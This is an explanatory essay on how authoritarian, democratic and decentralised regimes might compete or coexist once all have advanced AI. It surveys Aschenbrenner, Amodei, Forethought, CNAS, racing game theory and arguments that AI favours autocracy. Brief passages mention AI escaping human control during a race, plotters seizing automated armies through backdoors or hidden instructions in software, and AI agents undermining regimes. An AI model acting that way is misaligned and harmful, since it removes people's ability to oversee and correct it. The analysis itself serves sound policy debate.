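# How authoritarian, democratic and decentralised regimes would interact under advanced AI

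## The three kinds of regime and the AI they would share

Countries differ in who rules them and in whether anyone can stop the rulers. Researchers in AI governance and international relations ask how such different countries would treat one another, and organisations that answer to no single government, once they all have advanced AI. Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research.

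Their answers differ widely. Some want democracies to stay ahead and set the terms, while others expect AI to favour authoritarian states. Some think different kinds of regime can coexist under deterrence and agreed limits. Others would spread power beyond states altogether, and still others suspect that rivals will copy one another until they govern in much the same way.

### Who holds power, and what they need from everyone else

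*AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018), a white paper for the US military's Joint Staff, defines a regime as including both the government and the structures through which the state deals with the rest of society. This broad definition is useful because the decentralised regime has no government at the top.

A techno-authoritarian regime is a state whose rulers use AI to monitor, persuade and coerce a population that cannot remove them. A leader, a party or a small circle holds power, and no court or election can overrule them. They are constrained instead by the risk of revolt, by rivals within the regime and by their dependence on other people. They need the population to work, pay taxes and stay quiet. They also need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could reduce that need more directly than any earlier technology.

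In a democratic regime, voters can remove the rulers, and courts, legislatures and a free press constrain them between elections. Such a state needs more than work and taxes from its people. It also needs votes, honest reporting, and officials who will refuse an unlawful order.

In a decentralised regime, power is spread among many local, civic, corporate or online bodies, and no single authority has the final say. Each body is kept in check mainly by the others and by its members' freedom to leave. The regime depends on voluntary participation because nobody can tax or conscript everyone. Such a regime could be a federation of self-governing towns, an online network with its own courts and money, or a territory where several companies run the policing. As the last example suggests, a decentralised regime may not be gentle or equal.

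How rulers treat a population has depended partly on what they need from it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites Van Noort's argument that large manufacturing workforces made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which shifted power from autocratic elites towards ordinary people. Democratic states of the early twentieth century adapted by introducing social insurance and formal collective bargaining. By the same argument, strikes would lose much of their force under all three regimes in an economy where AI does most of the work.

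These are ideal types, and real countries mix them. The United States has elections and courts, but private companies own its leading AI models. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, and points out that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI index. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, compared how eight countries, including the United States, China and Russia, govern AI at home. They found that richer states with stronger research tend to share the job among local governments, companies and research institutes, but note that most states also need some central control. How a state regulates AI tells us little about who can remove its rulers, though, because a one-party state can let its provinces write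 the rules without giving up one-party rule.

### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of the narrow corridor places the regimes on two axes, the power of the state and the power of society. Where the state overpowers society, there is a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state. Where the state is too weak to provide basic services, keep order or protect rights, there is an "absent Leviathan". Liberty survives in the corridor between them, where a strong state and a strong society check each other.

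Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why that space is narrow. State and society both keep trying to expand. The right balance depends on a country's history and economy, so one country can't just copy another's. New technology can also shift the balance from outside. They call the balance "meta-stable", meaning that it holds under ordinary pressure but a large enough shock can end it.

AGI could push a society in either direction. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how easily a society can be measured. AI that watches every camera feed and reads every record makes a society far more legible, and cheap monitoring encourages what Bullock and colleagues call perfect enforcement. They give the example of a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, overseen by the American road-safety regulator,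 because the software rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. It had learned this from human drivers, who do it all the time, and the law leaves traffic officers to decide when it matters. In software, every instance was visible. If the same standard were applied to people, laws that seem tolerable because officers enforce them loosely would become harsh, and society would move towards the despotic Leviathan.

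The state could start to become absent when private actors get the same AI tools. AI could help people build financial structures and synthetic identities that no tax office can trace, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could overwhelm regulators. Organisations of hundreds or thousands of agents might also outcompete older, hierarchical institutions. The state would then lose control, and the public would stop believing that it deserves to govern.

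Bullock and colleagues classify dangers more than they forecast, and they rely on analogies with the printing press, the factory and the internet. They follow one society at a time and treat rivalry between countries as something that adds to the pressure on it. When several regimes interact, that rivalry may itself drive a democracy out of its corridor, because it sees an authoritarian neighbour profit from surveillance and fears falling behind.

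In a decentralised regime, the job of providing security and law is split among many bodies. Such a regime is an absent Leviathan only if they fail to provide them. If between them they police the streets, enforce contracts and protect the weak, the lack of a central authority is no more a breakdown than the lack of a world government is.

AI might make such an order easier to run. Bullock and colleagues expect agents to gather information, negotiate and enforce deals so easily that people could settle many conflicts without a regulator. Suppose a workshop disturbs its neighbours at night. Each household's agent states how much the household values quiet, the workshop's agent offers payment or shorter hours, and software releases the money once sensors confirm that the terms have been met. Economists call this a Coasean bargain, after Ronald Coase. It is harder to deal this way with a workshop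 that refuses to pay or an armed group that never joined the scheme. Bullock and colleagues also warn that the same ability to coordinate could serve an AI-assisted coup. A decentralised regime can fairly be judged by whether someone who has lost out to a stronger neighbour can get a ruling and have it enforced.

### Where the comparison came from

In 2018 the neuroscientist Nicholas Wright published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that framed much of this debate. Public discussion of AI then focused mostly on machines escaping human control or taking people's jobs, and Wright added a third worry. He argued that AI might let governments repress their people and still grow rich, a combination most political theorists had for decades believed was impossible. Censors could let commercially useful information through while blocking political discussion. Prediction systems fed with tax, medical,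 bank and location records could identify likely dissenters early, and citizens who knew this would censor themselves.

Wright thought that if the model merely looked plausible, governments would stop feeling any pressure to liberalise, and that this would be enough to start a new contest of social systems between liberal democracy and "digital authoritarianism". He did not claim that the model would work in the long run.

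He went on to edit the Joint Staff white paper, which also sorts regimes into three types. Its third type is the hybrid, between democracy and authoritarianism, with Russia as the example. Neither text includes a decentralised regime. Both also deal with much weaker AI than exists today. The advances that Ahmed and colleagues describe were mainly in perception, such as recognising faces and speech, and surveillance built on them still needed a lot of human work. On those assumptions, AI is a tool that officials use, and the question of whether it could replace them is newer.

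In *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) uses a different set of three, sorting the leading digital powers by how they regulate the digital economy. The American model is market-driven and limits government interference in innovation and speech. The Chinese model is state-driven and serves economic growth and the Communist Party's control. The European Union's model is rights-driven, with regulators stepping in to protect privacy, dignity and fair markets. The American model spreads through companies' products, the Chinese model through networks and data centres that Chinese firms build abroad, and the European model through rules that others adopt.

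Two of Bradford's three empires are democracies, so her scheme divides one regime type between two categories, and it has no category for an order without a central regulator. She grants that each model contains something of the others, since markets do not always win in the United States and the state does not control everything in China. The legal scholar Wenlong Li, whose criticism appears in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, thinks the labels still leave out how complicated each regime is inside and how much it changes.

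In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (2023), Bradford argued that the American model was losing its appeal and that the more important choice would be between European and Chinese regulation. She may yet prove right about rules, but for the supply of AI, countries still look to the United States as well as China. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, October 2026) describes other countries trying to draw on both blocs without alienating either.

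### What it means for all sides to have AI

The premise that every side has advanced AI sounds simple, but it can describe three quite different worlds.

One is equal capability, where each side can build or run systems as good as anyone's, and outcomes differ because of how the regimes use them. But models give better answers when they can use more computing power on a problem, so two governments with the same model and very different numbers of chips do not have equally capable AI.

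Another is access with a lag, where the follower has today what the leader had some months ago. The lag matters more when progress is fast. Three months is a nuisance when models improve slowly, but it could decide a conflict if the leader uses that time to find flaws in the follower's computer networks or to build an even better model.

In the third of these worlds, one side uses a system that another side controls. A government that rents a foreign model over the internet loses its advanced AI if the supplier, or the supplier's government, ends the contract. Hosting the machines at home only partly helps. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that Stanford researchers found "sovereign AI" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give countries more say over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology.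 An open-weight model is harder to take away because its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Its users still depend on the developer to release the next model.

In December 2026, American companies have the leading closed models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed model on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind, by the measure used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to American companies' internal models could be larger. Almost everyone else relies on American or Chinese models, and no middle power can match either country on its own, according to Brookings' *Middle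 power AI agency* (2026). A decentralised group that wants the most capable model it can run on its own machines will now probably choose one from China, which Ahmed and colleagues class as authoritarian.

### Three pairings

Wright's contest had two sides. Adding a decentralised regime creates three relationships, each with different stakes.

| Pairing | What they compete over | What they might coordinate on |
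| --- | --- | --- |
| Authoritarian and democratic | Influence over undecided countries, technical standards, military advantage | Preventing escalation in a crisis; keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists |
| Authoritarian and decentralised | Control of information, money and people that can slip across a border | Trade, including in hardware and open-weight models; leaving each other alone |
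| Democratic and decentralised | Taxes, jurisdiction, the right to regulate powerful private bodies | Defence against intruders; privacy technology; common rules for identity and contracts |

A decentralised regime adds a difficulty to every entry in the right-hand column, because nobody can sign an agreement for all its members. States can sign agreements, but a state that expects to be stronger later may be unable to promise credibly that it will not exploit that strength.

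Fear complicates all three relationships through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. For example, Ahmed and colleagues write that the more China relies on vast digital systems to govern at home, the more tempting those systems become as targets for its adversaries. They say the resulting insecurity in Beijing could cause each side's fear to increase the other's.

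The danger of such a spiral depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. When defence is easier, a regime can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, but even a cautious government has a reason to strike first if attack is easier.

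## The case for democracies staying ahead and setting the terms

People who want democracies to lead in AI think that whoever first has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, could defeat everyone who lacks it. If an authoritarian state got it first, its rulers might never lose power. They conclude that democracies should develop superintelligence first, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

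Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published his own version that October and has revised it several times since. Outside the AI companies, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most capable AI.

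### Win first, then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

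Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give one side a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the other side, since better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI sped up AI research enough.

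An authoritarian winner would also have little to fear at home, since a robot army and police force that obeyed one leader would never mutiny or side with protesters. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to correct their mistakes. By that reasoning, a permanent American order would also be a mistake.

He also thought a lead would make AI safer. The most dangerous period would come when AI began to improve itself quickly, and developers might then have to stop for, say, six months to make sure they could control it. A country two years ahead could do that, but one only two months ahead couldn't, because it would fear that its rival would carry on.

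Aschenbrenner called the idea of agreeing with a rival to slow down together "fanciful". He argued that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke the agreement could win outright. He proposed offering a deal later, once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He modelled this on the nuclear bargain, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime and backed the arrangement with military power.

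Part of the essay is out of date. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, though he warned that China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. Raschka measured a gap of three months, so there is no public sign of the two-year lead that the plan relies on. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

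### Amodei's entente

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than continuing it. If everything went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

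*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, identifies two ideas that were new, unlike the chip controls: offering autocracies AI's benefits in exchange for giving up the contest, and then using AI to defeat their censorship. Amodei imagined that dissidents everywhere would carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators would be unable to block it.

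This offer differs from Aschenbrenner's, which promised non-interference. A ruler who read Amodei's essay would expect the coalition to help his opponents as soon as he stopped competing, so he would have good reason to refuse.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei keeps the coalition but adds limits on its members. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI, autocracy and a surveillance state. But he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own. A drone army or a surveillance system needs very few people to run it, so there may be nobody left to refuse an unlawful order. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules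 out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but he would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close scrutiny. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses, and suggests that some should count as crimes against humanity.

In the same essay, Amodei answers people who think he exaggerates the danger because nuclear weapons or a balance of power would contain it. He argues that nuclear weapons might not prevent conquest, because powerful AI might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a country that fell to surveillance and propaganda might never face a clear moment for retaliation. A balance of power might not last, he says, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader may pull away. He adds that even if it did last, each autocracy could still crush its own people.

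In mid-2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out membership terms for the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. In 2024 a country had to support a campaign to promote democracy in order to join. Under the new terms it has to give up certain uses of AI instead, which a fairly mild autocracy might conceivably accept.

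Then in September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which AI models improve, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made at about the same time. Critics attacked the essay from both sides. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that it would give away the lead. A freelance policy adviser, in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), thought it unrealistic to call China "militarily existential" and then expect it to negotiate. Both objections point to a real difficulty. A country whose safety depends on its lead can slow down only as far as the lead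 allows, unless its rival slows down too, and the rival is less likely to do that after reading that it must never be allowed to win.

### If the first AGI project became a world government

Aschenbrenner and Amodei say little about who would govern the winning coalition. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses this question in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026).

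Suppose that developers can get AGI to behave as they intend. The obvious candidate to decide what it should do when its written rules are unclear or need changing is the project's governing board. The board would then control the first AGI and, through it, the systems that AGI helps to build. If those systems improved fast enough, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that it might automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would in effect have become a world government, though nobody had founded it as one. It could choose to give its power away, for example by publishing its models, but people outside the project would have no say in that choice.

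How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how much the project needs outsiders along the way and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A single government is harder to restrain, though other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips. A consortium of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to restrain.

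Forethought still prefers the consortium. A company's AGI might answer only to its chief executive, and a single government might turn authoritarian, whereas partners with real control could oppose a member that did. It would limit the consortium to democracies, at least at first, for three reasons:

- The United States would be unlikely to hand so much power to the whole world, and pressing it to do so might lead it to go ahead alone.
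- Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.
- Across 24 countries, 64% of survey respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%.

Under the arithmetic in the second reason, every tenfold increase is an equal gain, so a final step that brings in most of humanity looks small. Someone in the excluded majority would probably judge that step by the number of people it adds.

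Votes within the consortium would have fixed weights. If votes followed population, a country could take control by adding people quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise children. With one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that weights that are fair today could become very unfair as populations change. The plan's expiry date would help with this, because members would renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did, and by then they would have AGI to help them think.

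Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible reassurance that it would not violate their sovereignty later. Without that reassurance, some might fear a world government and respond by stealing the models, cutting corners on safety or attacking. Forethought's proposal would still give authoritarian states little formal power, so they would have to rely on a promise from people who could soon break it without consequences.

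The note describes these conclusions as weakly held. It argues only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes such features more desirable, and leaves open whether they are desirable overall.

### From technology to power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also argues that the United States should stay ahead of China, but it expects less from AGI. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a lower cost than by other means, and would sometimes fail.

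The report describes five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: faster growth and production, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and later political effects. It also divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur because AGI might arrive gradually or unnoticed. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's timetable, which places the offer to China at the point when everyone can see who will win.

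Three of CNAS's nine recommendations are about keeping the lead: the government should stop American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, balance near-term bets on AI against long-term ones, and track progress towards AGI. Three more call for limiting authoritarian digital infrastructure, offering other countries AI that suits democracy without needlessly restricting their choices, and cushioning AGI's social effects at home. The last three deal with China directly. CNAS wants Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with its allies and China, but also to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

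The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks, which gives later negotiations something to build on. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, however, both plan for a China racing as hard as it can.

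### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of the case for racing but conclude that states should not race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

On those assumptions, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. It would have to act before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, each with a problem. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The United States might keep its project secret, but that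 is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it has a good chance of winning, but then the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because stopping China from stealing the models, which would erase the American lead, makes an attack more tempting.

If the same premises hold, humans are also more likely to lose control of the AI. Rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, which gives researchers the least time to check that their methods of control still work. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) also criticises the entente because it risks loss of control, and argues that it harms American security whatever one's politics. It recommends building "tool AI" instead.

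Aschenbrenner anticipated much of this. He wrote that the temptation to strike first would be "tremendous" and that a close race could end in catastrophe. He proposed building a bigger lead, which would give the leader time to be careful, and then making an offer generous enough to prevent a last-ditch attack. This is a weak answer to the risk of war, because a rival would attack before the leader was certain of victory and made the offer. Forethought's advice to reassure outsiders from the beginning addresses that risk better. Aschenbrenner's proposal is a stronger answer to loss of control, though it works only if the leader is willing to give up lead time to be careful.

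Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They treat the decision as a game in which two countries each choose to race or hold back. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assign, then revise them in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs, with Katzke and Futerman's figures in the last row.

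| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects several separate dangers. AI might escape human control, but people might also misuse AI that obeys them, start a preventive war, suffer one disruption after another until society breaks down, or gradually hand over power to AI because of competition. Technical work on making AI obey its designers addresses only the first of these dangers. Racing also undermines that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and a test that finds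 a system dangerous is of little use if nobody is prepared to stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country with very advanced AI might be able to defeat one with today's systems but not one whose AI is only a step behind. The leader would need a large lead, and rivals could keep it small by stealing its models, training their own on its outputs or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubted that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance.

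The third revision matters most. In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers is meaningful, but it is still useful to calculate with them. In the first three rows, a country should race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. In the fourth, it should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. With Katzke and Futerman's figures, the threshold is one in nine. The decision changes once mutual restraint is clearly worth more than winning alone, and each country then does best by doing what the other does. The dangers of racing and the doubts about dominance are not enough to change it by themselves.

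Aschenbrenner would reject the last two rows because he thinks mutual restraint would not last and is therefore worth little. Amodei would reject the third row because he expects a lead in AI to reinforce itself. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational country builds superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead.

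The 20% in that example is fixed. If American restraint made China less likely to build superintelligence, and inspectors could confirm it, the better choice could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that one country's racing encourages the other to race. In mid-2025 they saw no real race under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many leading models. CNAS's assessment of China a year later partly supports this view. Even a critic like Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he wants supporters of the race to say which capabilities they mean to lead in, by how much and for how long, and to explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances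 matter too.

### Whether the leader would stay a democracy

Superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower the institutions of the country that built it. Whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning a race to superintelligence would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to protect. Speed and secrecy would make this worse, because the public would have no say in how the system was built or who controlled it.

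*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a response to Amodei in the American magazine *Current Affairs*, objects to sorting countries by regime. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, whereas foreigners should worry about whether it is aggressive abroad, and it points to the United States' recent use of force against other countries. Amodei's concern about autocracies goes beyond their present foreign policy. He fears that a government with overwhelming AI could dominate other countries as well as its own people, and he thinks repression inside China would be terrible even if it stayed there. Still, the objection weakens any argument that a country is safe for others simply because it is democratic.

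Forethought proposes sharing control among members, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could resist. This protects the others only if they have some power beyond their votes. If every data centre were in the United States, an American president could ignore the board and still control the computing hardware.

Amodei would use law to limit how governments use AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and put those used abroad under the oversight of courts and legislatures, possibly with an "off switch" held by judges. He would stop agencies from buying bulk data about citizens, and give anyone facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Legislators would have to pass most of these laws before the systems exist, while officials still need their consent. In the same essay, Amodei warns that Congress can take several years to act,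 and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses.

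## The case that AI favours authoritarian states

Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry that an authoritarian state might reach superintelligence first. Other writers think authoritarian states could gain even if every country had the same AI at the same time. In their view, democracies have usually outperformed dictatorships because modern states needed a lot from ordinary people and got more of it by giving them a vote. A state with advanced AI would need much less from them.

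### Why rulers shared power

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) examines why a ruling elite would hand power to people who had less of it. The paper reviews research on how democracy spread, concentrating on countries whose rulers gave way without a revolution.

War was one reason rulers extended the vote. States used to win wars with large armies of citizens, and rulers found it easier to raise those armies when they offered political rights in return. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and taxpayers wanted votes in exchange for their money. Industry gave rulers another reason, because factory owners came to depend on educated workers. Growth also narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so elites had less to fear from letting the poor vote on taxes. If taxes rose too far, elites could move their capital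 abroad, which landowners could not do with land.

Von Knebel gives less weight to rulers' fear of revolt. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. If von Knebel is right, robots' ability to crush an uprising would matter less than their ability to replace soldiers and workers.

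Historically, democracies have done better than dictatorships in growth, war and decision-making. Acemoglu and colleagues found that income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic. Democracies won most of their wars, partly because leaders who could lose office were careful about which wars they started. Democracies also handled information better than the Soviet Union, whose planners could not process enough of it to allocate resources well. The evidence on innovation is mixed. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no link. Von Knebel warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

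In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel had reached a similar conclusion from long-run history. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse, as ancient Greece's trend towards democracy did. Garfinkel also argued that in a fully automated economy, strikes and refusing conscription would both achieve little. Most people might live on welfare payments, which would give them more reason to demand redistribution, while elites would no longer get anything in return for it. He thought a major decline in democracy more likely than not, though he had limited confidence in any theory of democratisation.

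Both writers use an explanation of how democracy began to predict whether it will last, but an established democracy has parties and courts that a new one lacks. *Why Democracies Survive*, which draws on evidence from 1920 to 2019, finds that democracies that started to backslide survived more often than they broke down. Von Knebel cites a much gloomier study, in which only a fifth of democracies that had begun to turn autocratic escaped breakdown. *Why Democracies Survive* credits competition between parties and, above all, economic development. That is reassuring only if wealth from AI supports democracy as wealth from industry did. Von Knebel suspects that AI wealth might work more like oil, which has made several dictatorships rich and stable.

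### What AI would have to replace

Von Knebel lists five ways AI could remove democracy's supports. Each would require automating something different, and progress as of late 2026 is very uneven.

The most basic argument is that rulers would no longer need large numbers of soldiers and educated workers. To replace soldiers, machines would have to choose targets, move, resupply themselves and hold ground with very few people in charge. Machines in Ukraine do part of this. AI World (2026) cites a field study by Bondar in which AI guidance raised the rate at which drones engaged their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. People still choose the targets, and the AI takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, describes a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects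 American forces to find it harder to spread AI through physical autonomous systems than through intelligence analysis and advice to commanders.

AI models can now do much of the office work done by programmers and analysts, though every large economy still depends on millions of educated people. These people may also keep their bargaining power. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, acknowledged that earlier technologies sometimes strengthened workers by making them more productive.

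AI could also widen inequality, which would make democracy more expensive for the rich. This would require machines to do most paid work and a few people to own them. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that the middle class will suffer first, because its salaries are higher and robots lag behind software. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares a state that lives on revenue from AI to an oil state, which has little reason to look after its people. So far this is mostly conjecture. Von Knebel found no conclusive evidence that AI increases inequality, and cites OECD research suggesting it may reduce inequality within occupations.

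Dictators might also become safer from their own armies, but only if they automated the police and the units that guard the capital, as well as the front line. China has invested in police robots, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, but its rulers still rely on human police and soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies could make coups more likely, because plotters could take control through a backdoor, a cyberattack or instructions that an insider hid in the software. Replacing officers with robots would leave a dictator with fewer people to fear, though each engineer with access to the system would be far more dangerous to him.

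*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. They keep order by threatening to punish people, and that threat may not work on an AI agent that breaks the law or undermines the regime. Automation would also leave them with more unemployed and angry citizens. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Harari assumed instead that AI "will probably always obey its human masters". The case for an authoritarian advantage depends on Harari being roughly right. Current methods of controlling AI are imperfect, so a cautious dictator has a reason to automate slowly. But if researchers anywhere find a reliable method, dictators can use it too.

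Von Knebel also thinks AI could favour whoever has the fewest scruples, since autocracies would be more willing to let machines decide whom to kill. Recent American policy makes this difference look smaller. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States promises to dominate autonomous weapons, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Pentagon memo of January 2026 that set out a strategy to speed up military AI. Anthropic refused a Pentagon request to change its terms on using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. However, Amodei explained, in a statement quoted by Vision of Humanity, that the models were not reliable enough, and better models could remove that objection. Public opinion is not much of a barrier either. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle supported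 military AI overall about as much as other respondents did.

The fifth argument is that AI could let autocrats process information and make decisions as well as democracies do. To do this, software would have to gather reports from the whole country, work out what mattered and issue sensible orders.

### Whether AI rescues central planning

Harari described democracy and dictatorship as two data-processing systems. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process that much information in one place fast enough. But machine learning works better with more data, so a government that ignored privacy and kept everything about a billion people in one database would get better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. If it also made everyone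 hand over their DNA and medical records, it would gain an enormous lead in genetics. Harari concluded that concentrating information, once the main handicap of dictatorships, might become their decisive advantage.

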